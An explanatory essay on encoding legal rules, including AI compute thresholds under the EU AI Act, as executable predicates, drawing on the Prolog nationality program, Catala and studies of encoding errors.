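# Translating legal AI rules into machine-checkable predicates, and the errors that result

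## From legal sentence to machine check

Several AI laws require a company that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation to notify a regulator, test the model or protect it against theft. Computers count computation well, so they seem well suited to applying such rules, and some researchers have proposed building these checks into the chips that do the training. Before a computer can apply a rule, someone must rewrite the legal sentence as a test that software can run. This takes several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of mistake.

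One simple rule, close to the definition in a 2025 California statute, is that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) is a frontier model. This is clear by the standards of legal drafting, but a programmer trying to implement it would soon have questions it doesn't answer. Do the operations of failed runs count, or only those of the run that produced the model? If a second company trains the finished model a little further, is the result a new model with its own small count, or the old one with a slightly larger count? Who supplies the total, and how accurate must it be?

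The programmer needs a predicate, which is a test on stated inputs that returns true or false. "Training compute is greater than 10^26" is a predicate with one input. A computer can evaluate it instantly once someone supplies that input. If the input is missing, or too imprecise to place on either side of the threshold, the result should be "undetermined". The predicate is a step between the text of the law and its effect on a company or a machine.

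| Link | In the example | The error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | The sentence containing 10^26 | The words miss their purpose: they catch harmless models (over-inclusion), let dangerous ones through (under-inclusion) or leave a case out |
| Chosen reading | "Trained" covers the main run and the same company's later refinements | Someone picks a meaning that a court would reject |
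| Formal predicate | Training compute > 10^26 | The code departs from the best reading, for instance by dropping an exception (an encoding error) |
| Inputs | A total from the developer's logs | The figure is false, missing or too imprecise |
| Verdict | True, false or undetermined | The software forces an undetermined case into true or false |
| Consequence | The developer must file a report | The system attaches the wrong act to the verdict, such as halting a run when the law asks only for notice |

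A mistake in an early step of the chain doesn't show up in later ones. If a predicate is based on a misreading of the legal sentence, it still returns a definite verdict when given a perfect measurement, and that verdict looks exactly like a correct one.

### What the number counts

The AI models these laws address are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training uses data to adjust these numbers until the model does its task well, and each adjustment requires arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

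This total is easy to confuse with speed, which chip makers state in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second in one common number format. Running at that speed for a week, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about two millionths of the 10^26 threshold. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running for ten weeks to reach it. A counter on a single chip therefore cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Somebody has to add up the counts from the whole cluster and decide which of them belong to the same model.

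Developers use the operations in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous amount of text, images or audio, and it learns general patterns from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time someone uses it.

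Regulators chose to count training compute mostly for practical reasons. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Heim and Koessler argue for such thresholds. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors on their training task, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. A cloud provider can confirm the compute figure without learning trade secrets. Evasion is hard because a company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. And because compute costs money, the burden falls on companies that can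 afford it.

Most of these advantages would carry over to an automatic check. But compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the law is meant to regulate, and Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter that picks out models for people to examine. The lack of a standard counting method doesn't worry them much, because the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a counting error of 20 per cent equals about seven weeks of growth. An error of that size hardly matters if the result is a letter to a regulator, but it matters a good deal if the check automatically stops a chip from running.

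Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability since Heim and Koessler wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning then usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. But a recital of the EU Act includes fine-tuning. So "trained" already has two reasonable readings, and our sample rule doesn't specify which one applies.

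### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

Programmers ran into these difficulties long before anyone regulated AI. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Fariba Sadri, a student working with the logic programming group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into executable rules in July and August 1983. She had no expert legal help. The 1981 Act suited the experiment because it mostly defines who is a citizen by concrete facts about birth and parentage, and there was no case law on it yet.

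The team wrote the rules in a form of logic that underlies the programming language Prolog: a conclusion holds if each of a list of conditions holds. Section 1(1), on citizenship by birth, comes out roughly like this:

- a person acquires citizenship on date D if
- the person's place of birth is the United Kingdom, and
- the person's date of birth is D, and
- D is 1 January 1983 (when the Act took effect) or later, and
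- on D at least one parent is a citizen or has settled in the country.

Every condition is a predicate, which further rules may define, as section 50 does for settlement. The program works backwards from a question through these definitions until it reaches conditions that no rule defines, where the user has to supply the facts. In the session that Sergot and colleagues print, the question is whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen in January 1984. The user enters Peter's place of birth, his father's name and his father's status on the day before the Act took effect. The program answers yes, under section 1(1), and the user can view the rules and facts behind the answer.

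The Act does not define some of its conditions, such as good character and sufficient knowledge of English. Lawyers call such phrases open-textured, meaning that they clearly apply in some cases but leave others undecided. The team did not try to compute these conditions. The program could either treat one as an assumption and return a qualified answer (Peter is a citizen if he is of good character) or leave the matter to the user. Leaving the judgement to a person and recording that the answer depends on it is a modest solution that has held up well.

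Even the precise parts of the Act required interpretation. Section 1(1) does not specify when citizenship begins, so the team assumed it begins at birth. For abandoned babies they assumed the day of discovery, because nobody is likely to know the birth date, though they conceded that the Act's logic points to birth. A student and her colleagues put these interpretations into the program without any court's involvement.

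Abandoned babies caused a worse problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog's "not" treats a statement as false whenever the program fails to prove it. This suits most of the Act's exceptions, because a general rule should apply to anyone for whom nobody has established an exception. (Logicians call this kind of reasoning default logic.) But when a baby's parents are unknown, the program fails to prove that a parent qualifies, concludes that no parent does, takes that as proof of the contrary and withholds citizenship from the children Parliament wrote the section to protect. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by making the user supply the negative facts about a parent, and only after someone had identified both parents. The same error in a compute rule would turn a missing log into a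 finding that the model is below the threshold.

The work also exposed a gap in the statute. If the parents are later identified and neither qualifies, the original conclusion must be withdrawn, but the Act contains no provision for withdrawing it. Sergot and colleagues saw that drafters could use formal rules to find such gaps in a bill before it became law, a use that has little to do with running the rules. The point came up again when they showed the program to Home Office officials in January 1984.

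"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" acknowledges that its axioms cannot be proved faithful to the Act in the way that a theorem can be proved from axioms or a program can be proved to meet its specification. The team arrived at the axioms by trial and error. Section 47, for example, makes a child legitimate when its parents later marry, so the program had to record on which date someone counts as a parent, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. The full encoding had about 500 rules, of which about 150 were running by December 1983 on a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team tried it on a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it as a working system. The project is good evidence that a self-contained, definitional statute can be translated into code, but it does not measure how many encoding errors remained, because nobody with legal training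 audited the rules.

### The OECD's proposal

The phrase "rules as code" came later, from Better Rules, a New Zealand government project that in 2018 spent three weeks trying to encode parts of the country's laws on rates rebates and holidays. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts 2020), turned the idea into a general proposal that governments publish an official, computer-executable version of some of their rules alongside the ordinary text. Ideally, the same team would draft both at once, so that problems found while coding could still change the wording.

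Mohun and Roberts distinguish machine-consumable law from machine-readable law. A statute in a well-structured online format is machine-readable because software can find section 12 and link to it. If the statute is machine-consumable, software can also take a person's circumstances and work out what section 12 entitles them to. At present, every bank, employer and government agency that needs a machine-consumable version translates the natural-language text itself, and the translations differ. Mohun and Roberts argue that one official encoding would make application more consistent, speed up services and lower compliance costs, and would let ministries simulate a rule before adopting it.

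The pilots that Mohun and Roberts report support a narrower claim, that encoding rules exposes gaps in them, as it did with the foundling. In early 2020 a Canadian team spent eight weeks encoding the rules on vacation pay for employees under federal labour law, chosen because they looked narrow and prescriptive. The team found that the regulations didn't cover how medical leave affects the calculation, which anyone running a payroll has to know. The pilots don't show whether official code makes government cheaper or fairer, and Mohun and Roberts acknowledge that they knew of no government using the approach on a large scale. They recommend it mainly for prescriptive rules that officials apply repeatedly, and say they don't want to replace judges. A single shared encoding removes the differences between private translations, but any error in it affects everyone who uses it. Mohun and Roberts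 leave open whether a government is liable when a business complies with official code that contains a mistake.

### Three things called rules as code

Diver points out in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the term has no settled meaning, and he arranges the possible meanings on a spectrum from tagging the headings of a statute to enacting law directly as software. This section distinguishes three uses because the same encoding error has a different status in each.

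In one use, rules as code means a program that applies the law. The Dutch tax authority calculates tax liabilities with rules written in RegelSpraak, a tightly restricted form of Dutch that a computer can execute. A chip that blocked training runs above a threshold would be another example. An error in the program does not change the law. An agency that ran the faulty nationality program would refuse the foundling, and the foundling's guardian could appeal, citing section 1(2). The difficulty is getting anyone to check the program's output. Diver warns that people may treat the output of something like a benefits calculator as legally accurate when it is not, and that software, unlike a written rule, takes effect without anyone interpreting it first.

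Others mean a published formal reading, an encoding that anyone can inspect, run and dispute while the original text remains the law. This describes much of the work in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, and most of what the OECD paper proposes. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter whom Diver quotes, says that rules as code need not be about automating decisions and should help people follow the logic of a statute. An error in a published reading spreads to everyone who copies it, so every office that copied it would refuse our foundling. But the error is also public, so a critic can identify the line that contains it.

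In the most ambitious use, the formal version has legal force, either because the legislature enacts the code itself or because courts treat it as authoritative. Diver discusses a scenario in which drafters regard the code as the law while the public reads a natural-language version generated from it. If Parliament had enacted the faulty nationality program in that way, the refusal would be legally correct, and the guardian would have no section 1(2) to cite against it.

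## Writing a statute as a program: the Catala language

Like the Act the British nationality team worked on, most statutes state a general rule first and limit it in later provisions. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that fits this structure. The paper works through a section of American tax law to show why statutes are hard to program.

### Section 121 of the US tax code

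Section 121 covers people who sell their home at a profit. Under paragraph (a), the profit does not count as income if the seller owned the home, and lived in it as a main residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Paragraph (a) alone would make the whole profit tax-free, but paragraph (b)(1) limits the tax-free amount to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises that limit to $500,000 for a married couple who file a joint return, if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement and paragraph (b)(3) bars neither of them. Paragraph (b)(3), which comes later in the text, denies the exclusion to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years.

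Suppose a couple makes a $400,000 profit selling their house. If they meet the conditions of (A), they owe no tax on it. If only the husband lived there long enough, (B) applies instead. Their limit is then the sum of the limits each would have had if they had never married, which is $250,000 for him and nothing for her, so $150,000 is taxable. A program has to apply the rule for single people to each spouse separately. It also has to adjust how long each spouse owned the house, because (B) treats each as owning it for as long as either of them did.

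Now suppose the couple met all the conditions of (A), the wife died in June 2024, and the husband, who has not remarried, sells in March 2026. His limit would ordinarily be $250,000, but paragraph (4) raises it to $500,000 if he sells within two years of her death and the couple met the conditions of (A) immediately before she died. The program must therefore apply (A) as of a day in June 2024, when no sale was taking place. A programmer who had written (A) as a test on the facts at the time of sale would have to make the date an input. Sadri and her colleagues had to make a similar repair when they found that the date on which someone counts as a parent could change.

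In most programming languages, a programmer handles the special cases first and the general case last, whereas legal drafters state the general rule first and the exceptions after it. To convert a statute into a program, the programmer has to read the whole section, work out which provisions override which, and reorder them, so the program no longer resembles the law. Even the numbering is unreliable, as in the U.S. Code's *Exclusion of gain from sale of principal residence* (2011), where the official text has a footnote because Congress enacted two paragraphs numbered (4).

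The loss of resemblance matters most when someone later has to check or amend the code. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, reproduces an expression from the official program that calculates French income tax and points out that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it models. The usual division of labour makes this worse. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration, where the lawyers turn the statute into a long prose specification and the programmers code from that, often without ever looking at the statute. The specification tends to be ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means. Each rule is translated twice, and either translation can introduce an encoding error.

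### Default logic

Under a statute, a new fact can overturn a conclusion that followed from the earlier facts, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. For example, the widower's exclusion no longer applies if it turns out that he claimed it on another house a year earlier.

Default logic allows for this. A default has three parts, written *a : b / c*. If *a* holds and nothing known contradicts *b*, then *c* follows, even if nobody has proved *b*. In section 121, *a* would be that the seller met the two-year requirements, *b* that no recent claim bars him, and *c* that his profit is tax-free. A refinement called prioritised default logic ranks defaults for cases where two apply and lead to different conclusions. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky argued that this version suits statutes best, and Merigoux and colleagues built Catala on it.

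Their early design let the program compare priorities while it ran. They gave this up because they found it almost impossible to explain, and because none of the American and French statutes they looked at needed it. Drafters settle which rule is an exception to which when they write the text. So in Catala the encoder gives each quantity a base definition and attaches exceptions to it, and exceptions to those exceptions where the law has them. The result is a tree that never changes. To find a value, the program checks the exceptions before the base definition:

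- If exactly one exception applies, the program takes its value and ignores the base definition.
- If no exception applies and the base definition's own condition holds, the program uses the base definition.
- If no exception applies and that condition fails, this branch gives no value, and the program falls back on whatever definition stands above it in the tree.
- If two exceptions apply at once, the program stops and reports a conflict.

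For the limit on tax-free profit, the base definition is $250,000 and paragraph (A) is an exception worth $500,000. If the encoder forgets to mark (A) as an exception, a qualifying couple has two limits of equal rank and the program stops, whereas an ordinary program would silently use whichever rule it reached first. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of either an encoding mistake or a serious flaw in the law.

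Catala also handles missing information more safely than the Prolog program did, but only partly. A yes-or-no condition is false until some rule makes it true, which is how most statutory entitlements work. Quantities have no default value, so the program aborts if it needs a figure that nobody supplied. That is the right behaviour for a compute rule with a missing log, if the encoder made the compute total an input. If the encoder instead wrote "exceeds the threshold" as a yes-or-no condition, it would come out false when the log was missing, which is the same mistake as the one about the abandoned babies.

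### Keeping the law beside the code

An encoder working in Catala pastes a paragraph of the statute into the file, writes the code for it directly underneath and moves on to the next paragraph. Computer scientists call this style literate programming. Paragraph (b)(1) of section 121, which sets the ordinary limit, is followed by two definitions. The first gives the limit its value:

`definition gain_cap equals $250,000`

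The second reduces the tax-free amount to that limit whenever the profit is larger. Further down, under the text of paragraph (b)(2)(A), comes the exception:

`exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000`

The encoder doesn't have to rearrange the statute's rules, because Catala's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, works out the order of calculation. The compiler also rejects circular definitions. It can produce a PDF of the annotated law for lawyers to read, according to the project's description on the package site for OCaml, the language the compiler is written in.

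Writing the code this way forces the encoder to state things that the text leaves out. Paragraph (a) requires two years of ownership and two years of residence, but they need not be the same two years, so the Catala version keeps two separate lists of periods. A tax regulation fixes a year at 365 days for this purpose, so the code requires 730 days. Software that counted calendar years would require 731 days whenever the period included a leap day, and would reject a seller who had only 730. To avoid this error, the 2021 version of Catala had no built-in year, and the encoder had to look up the number of days and type it in.

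### What the team tested in 2021

In four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, Merigoux and colleagues encoded section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, which a lawyer had picked as one of the hardest in the code, as far as paragraph (b)(4), about 15 per cent of the section's text. From this they estimate that a small team could encode the whole code in a few years, but part of one section is limited evidence for that. In a more substantial test, they encoded the complete calculation of French family benefits, which the state pays to households according to the number of dependent children. The rules are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding ran to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and the compiled program calculated a household's benefit in half a millisecond.

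The Catala team also proved part of the compiler correct using F*, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This part translates Catala's default logic, with its trees of exceptions, into the ordinary operations of a conventional programming language. They proved that if the original program produces a value, the translated program produces the matching value. The proof took 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work, during which they discovered that their original theorem was false and had to restate it. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language. The compiler that people use has a separate version of this step, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the proved version by reading the two side by side.

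A proof of this kind rules out a compiler that mistranslates a correct encoding. It does not rule out an encoding that misreads the statute, a limit Sergot and colleagues had conceded in 1986. Merigoux and colleagues call the result "correct-by-construction", but the phrase can apply only from the Catala code onwards.

People have to judge whether the code matches the law, so the team tested how well lawyers could do it. They recruited 18 law students in Paris with no programming experience and gave them the text of section 121's first paragraph with the Catala version. The students read the code for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire, then asked the team questions for fifteen minutes and filled it in again. Most of their answers became more positive the second time. But the team had planted an error in the code by changing "less than or equal to" to "greater than or equal to". At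 the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of those seven had spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues consider this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and suggest that so many other students declined to certify the code because they were French and unfamiliar with American tax law. But five people vouched for code that contained a reversed inequality. The study was small and, as the researchers acknowledge, not rigorous, and a specialist would probably do better. Still, the same error in a compute rule would regulate every model below the threshold and none above it, so it would be unwise to rely on a reader noticing.

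The project's best-known result is an error the team found in the code of the French state's online simulator for family benefits. They ran test households through the simulator and their own encoding of the rules, and the answers agreed. The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so they turned to its source code, which was public as part of a project called OpenFisca. There they found that OpenFisca applied an income cap to single-child families in France's overseas territories, although article L755-12 of the Social Security Code exempts them. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the code after the team reported the error.

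The bug was in the program behind the simulator, which tells people what benefits to expect. The 2021 paper reports no error in the software that makes the payments, but later writers have exaggerated the finding. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, places the bug in the family-benefits agency's production software. The team's tests had missed the omission, and the team found it only by reading 365 lines of Python alongside a complete encoding of the statute. They could do this only because the code was public.

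### Catala since 2021

The next, larger project encoded France's housing benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year and reach more than 5.5 million recipients (Merigoux 2022). Governments had added to the rules since 1945, leaving six modes of calculation and many special cases. The government's published material on the calculation runs to 80 pages. The aim was to replicate CRISTAL, the system that the national family-benefits agency, CNAF, already uses to calculate these payments (Merigoux 2023, *Experience report*). Few academic encodings of law had attempted this, and it is a harder test than writing a new program because the results must match those of an existing system.

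Adding one month to 31 January gives different dates in different software libraries, and the law often doesn't specify which is correct. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found problems in the off-the-shelf date software that Catala had been using and replaced it. An encoder can now specify how to round dates in a given provision when a legal source settles the question. When none does, an analysis tool tries to prove that the choice of rounding doesn't affect the result, and flags the calculation for human review if it can't.

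Another tool, *CUTECat* (2024), generates test cases automatically. It runs a Catala program on a specific set of facts and records each condition the program checks. It then solves for a new set of facts that would change the result of one of those conditions, and repeats the process with the new facts. This search can find the rare household to which two exceptions apply at once. It will not detect a rule that is wrong but consistent, such as a reversed inequality, unless someone knows the right answer.

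Language models can also write Catala. *Closing the Loop* proposes having the models translate statutes, regulations and precedent into an extended version of the language. It treats the translation as a random process, in which the same text can yield different programs. A compiler will reject a program that breaks the language's grammar, but it would have accepted the students' faulty version of section 121.

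Government use of Catala has lagged behind the research. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (March 2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with CNAF and the other with the DGFiP, France's tax administration, and mentions no system in production. Some years earlier, according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, the DGFiP was moving its income-tax program to Mlang, a modern compiler for the specialised language the program already used. This let it keep its existing encoding of the law. Work on Catala continues, and code.gouv.fr, a French government site, records a change to its code on 27 May 2026.

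COHUBICOL is a legal research project that assesses software of this kind. Its *Catala* objects to the claim on the language's website that Catala is designed to achieve "semantic equivalence with the law itself". The programmers and lawyers who encode a statute usually have no authority to decide what it means, but people may treat their encoding as authoritative anyway. Courts continue to interpret a provision after it is encoded, so the code needs continual upkeep. The provision's meaning may also depend on other sources, such as fundamental rights, that the text beside the code does not mention. Catala's developers do tell encoders to gather the relevant orders and previous cases before they start, which partly addresses this last problem. That advice does not take the question of authority any further than Diver's distinction between a published reading and enacted code.

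### Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act in Catala

The EU AI Act's rule on the most powerful models suits the same treatment because it also consists of a default and its exceptions. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, carries "systemic risk" if (a) it has high-impact capabilities, or (b) the European Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The procedure is on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which has the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission and may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative.

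In Catala's notation, slightly simplified, the structure takes three rules:

```
scope SystemicRisk:

  # Article 51(1)(a) and 51(2): capabilities, found or presumed
  label point_a
  rule classified_under_a under condition
    capabilities_found or training_compute > 10^25
  consequence fulfilled

  # Article 52(2) and 52(3): the provider's rebuttal
  exception point_a
  rule classified_under_a under condition
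    rebuttal_accepted
  consequence not fulfilled

  # Article 51(1)(b) and 52(4): designation
  rule systemic_risk under condition
    classified_under_a or designated
  consequence fulfilled
```

The program takes the training compute and three yes-or-no inputs: whether an evaluation has found high-impact capabilities, whether the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, and whether it has designated the model. In the cases below, no evaluation has found such capabilities.

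| Training compute | Rebuttal accepted | Designated | Systemic risk | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | No | No | False | No rule applies, so the condition keeps its default value |
| 2 × 10^25 | No | No | True | The presumption applies |
| 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | False | The rebuttal overrides the presumption |
| 9 × 10^24 | No | Yes | True | Designation does not depend on compute |

The program is simple, but a wrong program can also get all four cases right. If the encoder attaches the rebuttal to `systemic_risk` instead of `classified_under_a`, every row of the table comes out the same. The two programs differ on a model at 2 × 10^25 whose provider won its rebuttal, and which the Commission later designates because its reach has grown. The program above returns true, which is the better reading, since Article 51 lists designation as a separate condition and nothing in Article 52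 exempts a model with a successful rebuttal. The altered program returns false. If the encoder had instead made both the rebuttal and the designation exceptions to the presumption, Catala would have stopped with a conflict, and the encoder would have learned that there was something to decide.

The exercise also exposes a gap like the one found by encoding the nationality statute. Under Article 52(3), a model counts as having systemic risk if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, but no paragraph covers what happens if it accepts them. The exception in the code relies on the obvious inference from 52(2) and on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which the model loses its classification once the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the arguments. Until then the provider's duties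 continue, because submitting arguments doesn't suspend them. The value "no" for `rebuttal_accepted` can therefore safely cover a provider that has made no argument, one that is waiting for an answer and one whose arguments were rejected.

Since a model's status can change, a full encoding would need dates, as section 121 did for the widower. To decide whether a provider was in breach last March, the program has to use the decisions in force then. The threshold also needs a date, because the Commission can amend it. Article 52(5) needs dates too, because it lets a provider ask for a new assessment no earlier than six months after designation. If the Commission designates a model on 31 August, six months later would be 31 February, which doesn't exist. Article 52 has no rule for this case, so the encoder has to find one elsewhere in EU law or choose one.

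The duty to notify is harder to encode than the classification. The provider has two weeks from the day the model meets the condition or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". A counter of operations could establish the day a training run passed 10^25, but the provider may have known months before that it would. The Commission's guidelines expect providers to estimate the total before they begin the large pre-training run, and to notify at that point if the estimate is above the threshold. The program then needs the date on which the provider knew the model would meet the condition, which someone has to establish from documents and witnesses.

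The other inputs are judgements too. To accept a rebuttal, the Commission must be satisfied that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risk. Under its guidelines, it weighs actual or forecast benchmark results and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, but disregards arguments that the provider's safety measures have dealt with the risk. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the same arguments could fail one year and succeed the next. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the Commission's reply, which may take months. Designation depends on criteria listed in an annex to the Act. Even the compute figure is the provider's estimate and depends on the choice of counting method.

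Merigoux and colleagues meant Catala for law that "leaves little room for interpretation", where the entities are well defined and nobody expects the person applying the rule to exercise judgement. Their examples are taxes, family benefits, pensions, monetary penalties and billing contracts. The presumption in Article 51(2) comes close to that description, but the rebuttal and the designation fall outside it. The code above handles them as the nationality program handled good character, by having a person supply the answer. COHUBICOL warns that people may use Catala to formalise law too ambiguous for deduction. An encoder would be doing this if they replaced `rebuttal_accepted` with a benchmark score so that the program could run without waiting for the Commission.

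## Mistakes made while encoding the law

An encoder who replaced the Commission's decision with a benchmark score would know that they had departed from the text, but most encoding errors are less deliberate. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), an article on American agencies that automated their welfare decisions, programmers put wrong rules into the software more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. These mistakes fall into a few kinds, and a check that catches one kind can miss another entirely.

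### Kinds of encoding error

The simplest mistake is to leave out an exception. Under section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code, some debts survive a bankruptcy, including student loans, unless repaying those loans would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependants. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had fifteen teams turn part of this section into a program that advises debtors. One programmer, working alone, left out the hardship exception, although it is in the first line of the paragraph on student loans. The program asked about student debt but not about hardship, so it treated every student loan as one that bankruptcy cannot cancel.

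An encoder can also join conditions with the wrong connective. If the Catala program for Article 51 had joined `classified_under_a` and `designated` with "and" instead of "or", it would have returned false for all four of its example cases, including the model at twice the threshold, whose classification is undisputed. Most encoders would notice that error, but legal lists are harder because drafters often write "and" where a logician would write "or". An exemption for "models used for research and testing" presumably covers a model used only for research, but someone could read it as requiring both uses. Several of the bankruptcy teams read the list in section 523(a), which names separate kinds of debt, as a set of linked conditions. They concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer admitted that this "doesn't seem right" but took it to be what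 the text meant.

Some errors come from conventions the law doesn't state, such as how to round an amount or a date. The programmer has to use some convention, and it is usually the software library's default.

A correct encoding also becomes wrong when the law changes and the code does not. Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that American agencies are routinely late in adding new federal and state law to their systems. In Colorado, programmers were late in adding cost-of-living adjustments to the state's benefits system, which made inaccurate decisions until they caught up. Similarly, a program that encoded the reporting threshold in the American executive order of 2023 would have kept classifying developers as required to report after the order was revoked in January 2025.

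Finally, a programmer or a lawyer may settle an open question without recording that it was open. To apply the hardship exception, most American courts ask whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. Many of the law students in the bankruptcy study replaced this test with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number. The poverty line is stricter than the law, since courts have cancelled the loans of people who did not live in poverty. A reader who doesn't know the case law has no reason to question the resulting code, because it contains a definite figure from an official source.

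### Two years after 29 February

Section 121 of the US tax code gives a widower the $500,000 limit if he sells the house "not later than 2 years after" his wife's death. If she died on 29 February 2024, the deadline is unclear because 2026 has no 29 February. If he sells on 1 March 2026, he is in time if the deadline moves forward to that day, but if it moves back to 28 February, he is a day late and his limit is $250,000.

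Common software gives both answers. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* shows that Java's date library rounds such a date down to 28 February, while the date utility in Coreutils, a standard set of Unix command-line tools, moves it to 1 March. Python's standard date module does not support adding months, which is less convenient but safer. A programmer who calls one of the first two has chosen a reading of the tax code, probably without knowing it. Monat and colleagues regard this choice as a legal interpretation that a citizen harmed by it could challenge in court.

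Lawmakers and courts in different places compute dates differently. Article 641 of the French code of civil procedure rounds deadlines down. Acts of the Council of the European Communities treat a month as 30 days, whereas the Indian Supreme Court held that a month varies in length for customs purposes. The American rules on computing dates for filing motions have 27 notes and amendments. No single convention built into a programming language could suit all of these rules.

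Rounding also breaks arithmetic rules that programmers take for granted. One month after 31 March is 30 April if the program rounds down and 1 May if it rounds up, and adding another month gives 30 May or 1 June. Adding two months in one step gives 31 May, which needs no rounding. A programmer who simplified "one month plus one month" to "two months" would therefore change the result. Monat and colleagues found that their own intuitions about dates were often unreliable. Before trying to prove a property, they tested it on automatically generated cases, and they found most of the counterexamples this way.

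Many ambiguous dates don't change a rule's outcome. If a rule asks whether a date plus one month falls on or before 15 March 2023, rounding can only move the result between the end of one month and the start of the next, so it never crosses the 15th. The team's analysis tool therefore checks whether rounding could change the final answer. It tracks the possible values of the year, month and day instead of testing dates one at a time, carries the calculation through once rounding down and once rounding up, and reports any case where the two answers could differ.

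The tool found several such cases in the Catala version of the French housing benefits. One calculation adds two years to a birthday, goes to the first day of the resulting month and checks whether the current date is earlier. For someone born on 29 February 2004, rounding down gives 28 February 2006 and therefore a limit of 1 February, while rounding up gives a limit of 1 March. The program's answer therefore depends on the rounding throughout February 2006.

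### Three encodings of one Copyright Act

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers have come to doubt programmers' earlier view that putting law into code is largely literal translation. If literal translation were possible, several people who separately coded the same provision should produce much the same code.

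In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded parts of the Copyright Act 1968 for a project with Data61, a unit of the national science agency. In the first week, each spent up to seven and a half hours encoding the same four exceptions to copyright infringement, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked in separate files and could not talk to each other. They used a language called Turnip, in which the encoder defines basic statements that can be true or false, called atoms, and then writes if-then rules that connect them. The rules can mark a conclusion as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. At the start of the second week, the three met for two hours to agree on a list of key atoms, then separately encoded three other sections, on the nature of copyright and its infringement.

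The researchers' software compared the text of the encodings. For each pair of encoders, it divided the number of atoms or rules they shared by the average number the two had written. The researchers then standardised names and tenses, repaired rules that would not run, and compared the encodings again.

| Average similarity between encoders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on key atoms |
|---|---|---|
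| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures overstate the disagreement because they measure differences in wording. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, and the software counts the two versions as different although they always give the same verdict. The figures don't show how often the three programs would have disagreed about an actual case. They also don't show precisely how much the meeting helped, because there were only three people and the sections changed each week.

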